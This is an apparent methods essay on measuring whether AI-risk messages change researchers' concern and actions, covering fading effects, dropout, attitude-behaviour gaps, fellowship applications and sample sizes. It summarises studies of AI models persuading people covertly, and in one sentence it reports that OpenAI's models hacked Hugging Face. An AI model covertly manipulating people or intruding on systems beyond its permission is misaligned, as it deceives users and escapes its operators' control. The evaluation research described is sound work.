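The two accounts both assume exponential fading, and their predictions differ most on the day after the message. By day 60 the predictions are only 0.03 or 0.04 SD apart, too little for a trial of this size to detect. An experimenter who can run two follow-ups should therefore hold one almost immediately. If each author's answers on the first two days had a correlation of 0.8 and nobody dropped out, the drop in the treatment effect between those days would have a standard error of about 0.045 SD, so a drop of 0.13 SD would be clearly detectable.

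Even then, politeness might not be the cause. The essay may have brought extinction vividly to mind for a few hours, which would also produce an effect of 0.30 SD on the first day and 0.17 SD on the second. Numerical anchoring, in which a figure that people have just read pulls their own estimates towards it, is also short-lived, according to Haaland and colleagues. An essay that mentions a 10% chance of catastrophe could move readers' estimates in this way without convincing them of anything.

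To separate politeness from brief persuasion, the experimenter has to vary who seems to be asking while keeping the delay the same. On the evening after the message, a random half of each arm could answer the concern question in the organiser's survey, and the other half in the apparently unrelated one. The treatment effect will be larger in the organiser's survey if politeness is responsible, and the same in both if the message had a real effect that was already wearing off. Repeating the comparison after 30 days, with new random halves, would show how the effects of politeness and persuasion each change.

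This design needs many more people because it compares the treatment effect in one half of the sample with the effect in the other. With 800 authors, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 0.14 SD, or 0.085 SD after adjusting for an answer given before the message, so a demand effect of 0.13 SD could easily go unnoticed. With a sample that size, a research group would do better to give everyone the unrelated survey and treat its result as the best estimate of the message's effect.

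Follow-ups can also make effects seem to last longer than they do, if people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. To check for this, Coppock and colleagues gave half of the returning participants another text before asking the questions again. The extra text made a negligible difference, which suggests that memory of the first survey wasn't why the effect lasted.

### People who don't come back

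Among the Mechanical Turk workers who read either an opinion piece or nothing, 84% returned for a follow-up after 10 days and 69% after 30. Only 62% of the policy professionals, who were not paid to take part, returned after 10 days. Chen and colleagues kept 66% of their participants for five weeks. Haaland and colleagues say that follow-ups usually take place one to eight weeks after the message, and that researchers tend to reach fewer people the longer they wait.

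Losing more sceptics from one arm than the other biases the estimate, as it does during the first survey. To see by how much, suppose the message has no effect on anyone's concern after 30 days. Half the authors in each arm are sceptics, who average 3 on the seven-point scale, and half are sympathisers, who average 5.

| Arm | Sceptics who return | Sympathisers who return | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
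| Control | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 4.00 |
| Message | 100 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 4.17 |

If some sceptics ignored the second survey because the essay annoyed them, the experimenter would record an effect of 0.17 points, or 0.11 SD, which is nearly all of the 0.12 SD in the worked example.

In this case the return rates are a sign of possible bias, since 70% of the control arm came back but only 60% of the message arm did. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive. If 120 sceptics and 160 sympathisers had returned from the message arm, its return rate would also be 70%, and the false effect would still be almost 0.10 SD. Coppock and colleagues found no significant relationship between the assigned text and whether people returned, but they acknowledge that their results also rely on an assumption about who comes back.

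Asking authors about their concern before the message makes the problem easier to detect. The experimenter can check whether the returning authors in the two arms had similar views at the start, and adjust for any difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used two further checks, reweighting and bounding. Reweighting gives more weight to returning participants who resemble those who left. Bounding estimates how far the result would change under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people. In the table above, the experimenter could calculate the effect without the 40 most concerned authors in the returning control group, then without the 40 least concerned, and see how much the estimate changes.

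The persistence ratio also has to compare effects in the same group of people. If the first effect comes from all 800 authors and the later one only from those who returned, the ratio may reflect a change in the sample. Coppock avoids this by calculating both effects among people who answered both surveys.

### A message shortly before a deadline

Fading matters less when people decide soon after seeing a message. Hill and colleagues studied county election results as well as voting intentions, and found that ads shown the day before the 2000 presidential election had about 28 times as much impact per viewing as ads from the preceding six weeks. Advertisers hadn't randomized the ads, so other campaign activity may explain some of the gap. But the result suggests that short-lived opinions affect votes, which still count after those opinions fade.

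Sending a message close to a deadline, such as the one for a safety fellowship application, helps most when the message's effect fades quickly. In the hypothetical trial, if the whole first effect was real, a message sent 45 days before the deadline would leave an effect on concern of about 0.08 SD on the final day, while one sent three days before would leave 0.27 SD. If 0.13 SD of the first effect was politeness, sending the message later would raise the effect on the final day only from 0.10 to 0.16 SD.

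Three days may be too late, however. A vote takes a few minutes, while a fellowship application may require a research statement and references, and a researcher may want to talk to her supervisor or family first. Two weeks might be a reasonable compromise. The effect on concern on the final day would then be 0.20 SD in the first case and 0.14 SD in the second. A short reminder near the deadline could help people who started an application and put it aside.

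Some people who apply while worried may lose interest before the fellowship begins, and decline a place or leave early. This is less of a problem if the first step leads to regular contact with the subject. Hill and colleagues argue that short-lived effects can last as long as the communication that produced them continues, as it would in a weekly reading group. Experimenters should time the follow-up around the next decision. If applications close ten days after the message, the effect on day 10 is more useful than the effect on day 60.

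## Do messages that change attitudes also change behaviour?

Concern that lasts until an application deadline helps a field-builder only if it leads some researchers to apply. People who feel strongly about something generally act on it more than people who don't. But the message that changes attitudes the most may not be the one that gets the most people to act. In experiments on petitions in the UK and on climate change in 63 countries, the messages that most improved attitudes did poorly at getting people to act. Neither experiment studied AI researchers, for whom the evidence is mostly what they have told the people who tried to persuade them.

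### Comparing people and comparing messages

An experimenter who wants to use a survey to choose the best message needs to know whether the messages that shift attitudes most also shift action most. Evidence that people with stronger attitudes act more doesn't establish this, because it compares people, not messages.

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Across 426 studies, the correlation between people's attitude to a behaviour and whether they later did it averaged 0.30. For intention, the average was 0.42. Both correlations were about half as large in studies that took account of people's past behaviour, since someone who exercises every week will tend both to approve of exercise and to keep doing it.

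These correlations can't predict what a message will do. Suppose that 12% of very worried researchers join a reading group when someone invites them, compared with 2% of all other researchers. If a message makes one researcher in ten very worried, a field-builder might expect the take-up rate to rise by

0.10 × (12 − 2) = 1 percentage point.

Using correlational data to predict how a message will change behaviour assumes that newly worried people behave like people who have been worried for years. Long-time worriers may have friends in AI safety, or may have chosen their research topic with the risks in mind. Someone who became worried ten minutes ago may have neither reason to act on that worry. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review, makes the same point about correlational studies in general. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) raises a similar objection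 to persuasiveness ratings.

Studies in this literature also typically measure attitudes towards the behaviour itself, for example by asking whether "my avoiding red meat" would be good or bad. Concern about AI is less closely related to joining a reading group, because a researcher can be very concerned and still think the group would waste her evening. Conner and Norman also report that behaviour correlates more strongly with whether people expect an activity to be pleasant or interesting (0.30) than with whether they consider it beneficial (0.19). If researchers are similar, asking whether they would enjoy safety research may predict their behaviour better than asking whether it is important.

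### Eight causes and a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages directly in two petition experiments, which they ran in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 UK adults in total, some of whom took part in both. The eight causes in each experiment ranged from electoral reform to the welfare of mother pigs. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and in the message arms the AI model was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

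| Action | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of the participant's own bonus donated | +4.9 points (£0.08) | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for the sponsor (up to 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

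Signing a petition took little effort, and in both experiments the conversations affected it more than any other action. The clicking task took more effort and had a small effect, which was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out the petition on child poverty. Participants were also paid about £12 an hour for their attention, unlike a researcher who opens an unsolicited email. The 19.7-point effect is therefore evidence that a short conversation can produce a low-effort action, but it gives little idea of how many researchers would apply for anything.

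### Information changed minds more than it produced signatures

The first experiment had 15 message conditions, formed by crossing five AI models with three kinds of instructions. The second compared eight persuasion strategies. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

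Correlations based on so few conditions are very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. For the first experiment, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1/√12 = 0.29. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, and converting it back gives correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. The table also includes correlations with how much participants said they had learned from the conversation.

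| Effects compared across conditions | Conditions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support and signing, first experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Support and signing, second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Learning and support, first experiment | 15 | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| Learning and signing, first experiment | 15 | −0.15 | −0.62 to 0.39 |
| Learning and support, second experiment | 8 | 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.97 |
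| Learning and signing, second experiment | 8 | −0.16 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

The first experiment is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, which would make attitudes a useful, though imperfect, guide to the best message, and with one of −0.4, which would make them worse than choosing at random. The abstract accurately reports "no evidence of a correlation", but one of the paper's headings makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of change are uncorrelated.

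Noise also pulls such correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so its signing rate had a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. If the real differences between conditions were about that size, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.7.

The results on information are stronger evidence that the messages that most change attitudes can differ from those that most change action. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support but not on signing, and the confidence intervals for the two outcomes don't overlap. In the second, giving people facts and evidence about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at raising support but the worst at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points against about 20 for the others. That gap of about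 4 points is more than twice its standard error. Hackenburg and colleagues registered this analysis before the second experiment, whereas in the first it was exploratory.

The most effective strategy for signing let the model choose freely among the other seven, and it raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. Asking people to plan exactly when, where and how they would act came second, at 21.2 points. An organisation that picked the information strategy because it did well on support would have gained 162 extra signatures per 1,000 people instead of 237. That is a substantial loss, though even the worst strategy worked well. Effects on support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 SD, so a study that measured only attitudes would have overstated how much the choice of strategy mattered for signing.

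### Persuading sceptics and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared people who already agreed with a petition with everyone else. Support rose mainly among people who didn't already agree, while the effect on signing came mainly from existing supporters. The analysis was exploratory, but they report that the pattern doesn't simply reflect existing supporters having no room left on the scale to express more support.

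They interpret the pattern as a difference between persuasion, which changes the minds of unconvinced people, and mobilisation, which gets sympathetic people to act. They suggest that information persuades people, but that mobilising them may take other techniques.

A simpler account could explain much the same pattern. Suppose that people sign once their willingness reaches 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A sceptic who moves from 2 to 3.5 has changed her mind considerably but still won't sign, while a supporter who moves from 5.8 to 6.1 will. If facts mainly move people in the lower half of the scale, they will have a large effect on attitudes and a small one on signatures, even though everyone has the same threshold for signing.

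If persuasion and mobilisation are separate processes, an essay that makes sceptical researchers more concerned about AI risk may never lead them to act without a separate prompt. On the threshold account, the essay has brought those researchers closer to acting, and a second essay might be enough. An experimenter could distinguish the accounts by checking whether sceptics who became more concerned respond to a later invitation more often than sceptics in the control arm.

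### Eleven messages about climate change

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages or short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 or to a control passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Participants could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the research team paid for a real tree for each completed page.

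| Outcome | Best message or exercise | Its effect on that outcome | Its effect on tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer to home | +2.3 points | Appeared to lower it |
| Policy support (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points | Appeared to lower it |
| Willingness to share a fact | Alarming "doom and gloom" information | +12.1 percentage points | Appeared to lower it |
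| Trees planted (0–8) | None beat the control text | – | – |

A different message worked best for each of the first three outcomes, and all three of those messages seem to have reduced tree planting, the one action that took effort. Yet within every arm, people who supported climate policy more strongly planted more trees. The data therefore clearly link people's attitudes to their behaviour, but give little evidence that messages which strengthen attitudes also increase action.

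The exercises that lowered tree planting were also the longest, and the planting task came at the end, so participants may have already used up the time they had set aside for the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each exercise, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting. That adjustment was exploratory, and people who spend longer on an exercise may differ in other ways, so it doesn't establish that those messages work. The task also had a low ceiling, since about half of participants completed all eight pages and could not have planted more.

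A messaging experiment on researchers could easily have the same time problem. If one arm reads for thirty minutes and the other for five, fewer people in the first may click through to a sign-up page, whatever they now believe. Giving the control arm a text of the same length solves this when comparing a message with the control. A fair comparison between two essays also requires similar lengths, unless the field-builder would actually send them out at different lengths.

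The alarming message is especially relevant because some AI risk essays resemble it. It increased willingness to share even among people who doubted climate change, but it appeared to reduce those people's support for climate policy. The sharing measure also recorded only a stated willingness to do something easy. An experimenter who used sharing as the behavioural outcome would have chosen a message that seems to have discouraged the harder task.

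In a linked forecasting study that used the American participants, behavioural scientists and other academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could accurately predict effects on tree planting, even compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, found that giving people feedback on their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental agencies promote it. Field-builders who rely on their own sense of which essay will bring people in may be making a similar mistake.

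### Evidence that intention is a better guide

Other research gives more support to survey measures. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned programme or message had significantly strengthened people's intention to do something. Conner and Norman describe this and several other meta-analyses, which found the average effects below.

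| Experiments pooled | Effect on intention or attitude | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 47 that raised intention (Webb and Sheeran) | 0.66 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 15 that did not significantly raise intention (same review) | 0.07 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 11 on intention and physical activity | 0.45 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 25 on intention and physical activity or diet | 0.64 SD | 0.41 SD |
| 87 interventions that changed attitudes | 0.47 SD | 0.38 SD |

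In the first row, behaviour changed by a little over half as much as intention. That ratio probably overstates the effect of intention, because in the second row behaviour changed by 0.20 SD even though intention hardly moved. Some programmes must have worked in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they could do the task. Compared with the second row, the first shows 0.59 SD more change in intention but only 0.16 SD more change in behaviour, or 0.27 SD of behaviour for each SD of intention. This figure is rough because the comparison between the two groups of experiments was not randomized, and they differed in other ways.

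Either ratio implies that a message would have a small effect on whether researchers take a first step. Suppose that 5% of researchers in a control arm join a reading group, and that an essay raises the average intention to join by 0.20 SD. If people's readiness to join follows a bell curve, the share who join would rise to 6.2% under the first ratio and 5.6% under the second. The effect may be smaller for harder actions, such as applying for a fellowship. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or the intention is unstable. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with unstable ones.

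Webb and Sheeran's experiments that raised intention more also tended to change behaviour more. The correlation across experiments was 0.57, much higher than the 0.05 and 0.18 for petitions. Part of the difference may be that Webb and Sheeran compared very different programmes, while every condition in the petition experiments was a short chat with an AI model, and correlations are usually weaker when the things compared are nearly alike. A field-builder choosing between two ten-page essays is closer to the petition researchers' situation, because the options are similar.

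The best evidence in favour of surveys is O'Keefe's (2021) *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 message variations, each a choice between two ways of presenting a message. O'Keefe compared effects measured in the same study and found that the relative persuasiveness of the two versions was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Intention was an especially good guide to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the paper among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour "do not always correspond", which understates the similarity it found.

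O'Keefe's result and the petition results can both be right. O'Keefe's paper is about kinds of message, and a pattern that holds on average over many studies may still fail for two particular essays. If most variations make little difference to any outcome, their effects on different outcomes will look similar for that reason alone. The petition experiments also measured support for a petition and its sponsor, not intention to sign. On this evidence, an experimenter who can't record an action should ask participants how likely they are to take one specific action, rather than rely on general concern to choose the best message.

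### What researchers reported after an interview

The closest evidence on researchers comes from Gates's 2022 interviews. At the follow-up, 51% of respondents said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15%, or about 12 people, said it had caused them to do something new at work. Given sampling error alone, the share of similar researchers who would report a new action could be anywhere from about 9% to 24%.

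A researcher asked whether an interview led her to do something new has to imagine the previous six months without it. She may credit the interview for a paper she would have read anyway, or claim a new action out of politeness. A control group could not have answered Gates's question unless Gates had interviewed them too, about something like computing budgets. It would be better to ask both groups whether they had read an alignment paper or started a related project since the spring, without mentioning the interview, and subtract the control group's share of yes answers from the treatment group's.

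Most of the likely errors would inflate the 15%, so it is more believable as a rough upper limit than as an estimate of the interviews' effect. The limit isn't firm, because people could have forgotten a small influence or acted after the follow-up. About 85% reported no new action, even though "new action" could include something minor. The difference between 51% and 15% is consistent with beliefs changing more readily than behaviour, but it is also easier to claim a changed belief than a changed working life. Since everyone had the same kind of interview, the results can't show whether a different approach that changed fewer minds would have led to more action.

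Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they were interested in working on alignment. Of the 55 with an answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought that advanced AI would never exist. If none of the 42 researchers without an answer had been interested, the share would be 13%. Almost all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or have a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Among those who weren't interested, some said it wasn't their problem to solve, given their other priorities and skills, and others wanted to see examples of the risks in existing systems.

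### Researchers who already agree

The 13 were open to the work but lacked a way to start, which a more frightening essay would probably not have given them. That makes them more like the petitions' supporters than the sceptics. Such researchers may be common, since most of the authors surveyed by AI Impacts wanted more safety research but presumably few do any.

The table shows how measuring only concern could lead an experimenter to choose the wrong message for this population. In this hypothetical example, 400 of 1,000 researchers are already concerned and 600 are not. With no message, 5% of the concerned researchers and 1% of the others would join a reading group, or 26 people in total. Essay A explains why an off switch might fail. Message B describes three open research problems and gives the time and place of the next meeting.

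| Result | Essay A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in concern among the concerned | None | None |
| Change in concern among the unconvinced | +0.50 SD | None |
| Average change in concern | +0.30 SD | None |
| Take-up among the concerned | 5% | 9% |
| Take-up among the unconvinced | 1.5% | 1% |
| Additional people who join | 3 | 16 |

Essay A has the same effect on concern that the hypothetical trial found. Essay B would look like a failure in that trial, but it is five times as good for next month's reading group.

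Essay A may still be worth sending if its effects last. Suppose it permanently moved 100 unconvinced researchers into the concerned group, and they then responded to B like the group's existing members. Sending B later would bring in eight more of them than if they had stayed unconvinced. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning researchers to A, B, both or neither. If those who received both joined more often than expected from the separate effects of A and B, raising concern would have made the invitation more effective.

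## Which actions by researchers can be recorded, and how large must the study be?

In the reading group example, message B brought in 16 more people per 1,000 than no message. An experimenter would need about 2,000 researchers in each arm to have a good chance of detecting that gain. Essay A brought in only 3 more per 1,000, and detecting that would take more than 90,000 researchers in total. By comparison, about 4,300 researchers answered the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

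A study can be smaller if it measures something easy to do, because more people will do it. But people also open links and tick boxes for many reasons unrelated to the message.

### From opening a link to starting a project

| Action | How to record it | Cost to the researcher | What else drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | A different web address for each participant | Seconds | Curiosity, a good title |
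| Asking for more reading | A box in the survey | Seconds | Politeness |
| Booking a call | A scheduling page, then a note of who turned up | Half an hour or more | Free slots, hope of funding |
| Joining and attending a reading group | A sign-up form, then attendance lists | A few hours | Friends, timetable, location |
| Signing a public letter | A personal link, or matching names with consent | Minutes, and some exposure | Employer, colleagues, wording |
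| Donating a bonus | Payment records | Whatever she gives | Income, trust in the charity |
| Applying to a fellowship | Matching with the programme's records, with consent | Hours, then tests and interviews | Career stage, deadlines, advertising |
| Being accepted | The programme's records | The whole selection process | Qualifications, number of places |
| Starting a project | A follow-up survey, papers and code | Months | Supervisor, funding, computing power |

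Click counts for personal links can be too high because many university and company mail systems open links automatically to check them for malware. Suppose that 10% of the control arm and 15% of the message arm open a link themselves, and that security software opens one link in five in both arms. The experimenter would record rates of 28% and 32%, and would need about 2,060 people per arm instead of 680 to detect the difference. Counting only people who press a button on the page avoids most of this problem.

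A participant can also ask for more reading out of politeness and then delete the email. The experimenter can send the papers through another personal link and record who opens them. Some people also sign up for calls and reading groups but don't attend, so sign-ups and attendance are both worth recording.

Colleagues may join a reading group together or stay away together. Assigning whole laboratories to one arm stops the message from spreading between arms, but five colleagues then provide less information than five strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of

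1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of participants per laboratory and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' outcomes. With five people per laboratory and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs 20% more participants.

The experimenter needs participants' permission to match them with an attendance list or a fellowship's records, and should ask for it before anyone reads a message. If the request came afterwards, a message could annoy some sceptics into refusing. The organiser of the group or fellowship could do the matching and return only a total for each arm, so that the experimenter never learns what any particular researcher did.

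### Why fellowship applications suit students

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a safety fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors' groups | 804 | 36.5% |
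| Ranked by at least one group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

For that cohort, MATS estimated that the general application would take one to two hours. Applicants who advanced then went through some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews between late January and March. The work test for one mentor's group takes about 12 hours. An experimenter who counts applications should therefore decide in advance whether submitting the general form is enough.

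A doctoral student has more to gain from the autumn 2026 fellowship than a professor does. It runs from 28 September to 4 December and pays $5,000 a month, with housing, meals and mentorship. A student may be able to take leave and would get a reference from a well-known researcher. A professor would have to hand over a term's teaching and may not need the supervision. MATS says its fellows include undergraduates, recent and current PhD students, industry professionals and policy staff. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an older survey, only 20% of respondents had a PhD.

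A professor who took a message seriously might apply to be a mentor rather than a fellow. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for a cohort that had 57 mentors and 98 fellows. An experimenter studying both students and professors could count an application to either role.

Applications are also rare among published researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues invited roughly 100,000 published AI researchers to their survey. Even if every applicant to MATS's summer 2026 cohort had come from that group, only about 2% of it would have applied. Many applicants are students who have not yet published, so the real share is surely much lower. If it were 0.2%, an experimenter would need about 11,700 researchers per arm to detect that a message had doubled it.

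Deadlines also affect the count. The general MATS application for summer 2026 was open from 16 December to 18 January, and the autumn deadline was 7 June. Someone who read a persuasive essay in late January had to wait months to apply. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, which should shorten the wait, but the follow-up period still has to include a deadline.

Participants in both arms may also see the programme's own advertising. One advert on a research mailing list mentioned a $15,000 stipend and said that 80% of earlier alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If adverts like this persuade many people in the control arm to apply, the experiment will measure only the message's effect on top of the advertising. That may be what a field-builder wants to know, but the result won't apply to a programme that nobody has heard of.

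### Acceptances and later projects

Acceptance depends more on the applicant's past work than on the message. In the largest MATS track, research skills count for 50% of the initial score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Reviewers multiply the research score by 0.60 if the applicant's experience is distant from the projects on offer. An applicant with 80 points on every component would score 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. A message that inspired researchers from unrelated subfields could therefore produce many applications but few offers.

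A limited number of places also distorts the comparison between arms. Suppose a programme has room for ten people from the experiment and would normally take five from each arm. If a message brings in stronger applicants, seven might come from the message arm and three from the control arm. The experimenter would record a gain of four fellows, although the programme still takes ten people. The distortion is small when participants are a tiny part of the applicant pool, but then the experimenter will have very few acceptances to analyse. If applications rose from 2% to 4% and 5.7% of applicants received offers in both arms, the experimenter would need about 20,600 researchers per arm to detect the difference in offers.

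New research projects are even harder to count. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni received 123 responses, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the accompanying analysis. Respondents from the two most recent cohorts had published less often (40% and 33%) than those from the two before them (70% and 75%), probably because they had had less time. An experiment has the same problem if it follows some participants for longer than others. The experimenter could instead search for papers and code from every participant exactly one year after the message, and have someone who doesn't know which text each person read judge whether the work concerns AI safety.

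### A petition and an invented non-profit

Petitions and donations are quicker to measure. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs and actions. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. The policy experiments are a useful template:

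1. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100.
2. Some discussed it with the model, which argued for one side. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.
3. Everyone rated the policy again.
4. Participants could say that they wanted to sign an anonymous petition matching their final view, and then write a short statement of support.
5. They could give up some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit with the same aim, in steps of 10%.

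People who had talked with the model were more likely to sign a petition for the side it had argued for, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. An experimenter who had recorded only donations would therefore have found no clear evidence that the model changed behaviour.

The petition result reflects both how many people favour the policy and how readily those supporters sign. Suppose that 50% of the control group and 70% of the message group end up in favour, and that 40% of the supporters in each group sign. The overall signing rates are then 20% and 28%. This eight-point difference is a real effect of the message, even though supporters are equally ready to sign in both groups. Comparing signing rates only among supporters would be a mistake, because the message has changed who belongs to that group.

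Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they were running the study with local civic organisations. These non-profits did not exist, and the researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window to check. Afterwards, participants saw a video and a written explanation and had to take a quiz on it. An internal ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

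Such deception is reasonable in a study of manipulation. Participants can't already have an opinion of an invented charity, and no real organisation receives money that people gave because a machine misled them. The deception is much harder to justify in a study of AI risk messages, because a machine learning researcher can look up the charity on her phone. If she finds nothing, she may stop believing the rest of the survey. If she learns the truth only at the end, she may remember the field-building organisation mainly for having tricked her. Using real organisations avoids the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, used real petitions and their sponsors.

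Three dollars is also a trivial sum for most researchers. An experimenter with 800 participants could instead give $200 to one in every 50 of them, chosen by lottery, and ask everyone beforehand how much they would donate if they won. The 16 prizes would cost $3,200. Any participant's decision might be carried out, so the experimenter would not need to mislead anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues' results in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. AI conference authors come from many countries, so randomizing separately within each large country would be sensible. Otherwise, one arm could by chance end up with more people from a place where signing is common.

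### What a signature reveals

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One version of the statement's site lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

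These are real actions by AI professionals on a question close to AI risk, and most signatories attached their names. But a signature is a weak measure of how worried someone is. In the published comments, one signatory at OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. One at Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and one at Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than improvise in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from such comments that signing doesn't mean agreement.

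The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the letter for asking only for preparation and leaving out the full scale of the danger, because more people could then sign. An experimenter could also get more signatures by weakening a letter's text, so signing rates for two messages can be compared only if the readers of both are offered the same letter.

The absence of a signature is even harder to interpret. thezvi quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google or DeepMind. These shares are rough, because the staff counts come from LinkedIn and the Google figure appears to divide signatures from anywhere in Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. Even if the ranking is right, Anthropic's employees may not be five times as worried as Google's. Anthropic publicly supported the letter and its chief executive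 signed, which probably made signing feel safer there. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reports that employees had passed the letter around before its release, so some who didn't sign may not have seen it in time.

The letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. Some people may have signed because of that news, and others because of a colleague's request or an argument they had read years earlier. To isolate the effect of a message, an experimenter could randomly assign researchers to read the message or a control text, then invite both groups, which would have seen the same news, to sign such a letter.

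Anonymous signatures would make it harder to count how many participants signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. If the same share of participants signed anonymously in an experiment that matched names against a public list, true rates of 10% and 15% would be measured as 7.7% and 11.5%. The study would then need about 920 people per arm instead of 680. Personal links would solve this if participants agreed to their use.

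### How many researchers a study needs

Two conventions determine most sample sizes. With 5% significance, an experimenter has a one in twenty chance of announcing an effect when the message does nothing. With 80% power, she has a four in five chance of detecting an effect of the size she planned for. For a rating, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²,

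where d is the effect in SD units. An effect of 0.20 SD requires 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per arm. For an action with take-up rates p₁ and p₂ in the two arms,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The table assumes that 10% of the researchers who receive an invitation take part, as in Field's study and the latest AI Impacts survey.

| Effect to detect | People per arm | Total | Invitations at 10% |
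|---|---|---|---|
| Rating up by 0.30 SD | 175 | 350 | 3,500 |
| Rating up by 0.20 SD | 390 | 780 | 7,800 |
| Take-up from 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,360 | 13,600 |
| Take-up from 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 2,280 | 22,800 |
| Take-up from 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 7,640 | 76,400 |

In the fourth row, take-up doubles, which would be a large effect for one essay. Even with an effect that large, the study would need more participants than the 1,580 who answered the latest AI Impacts survey, and more invitations than the roughly 16,000 that AI Impacts sent. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited enough people, but at their response rate of about 4%, the study in the fourth row would require 57,000 invitations.

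By the same calculation, Field's small experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.85 SD, or 0.5 SD if participants' earlier answers predicted their later ones very well.

A small pilot can reveal a wrong assumption about the control arm's take-up rate before the main study starts. If none of 100 researchers who receive the control text joins the group, the true rate could still be as high as 3% but is very unlikely to be 10%. An experimenter who had planned on 10% should choose an easier action or recruit many more people.

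### What an earlier answer can save

If the experimenter asks for a rating before the message and adjusts for it, the required sample falls to

n × (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting 0.20 SD takes about 140 people per arm instead of 390. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 290.

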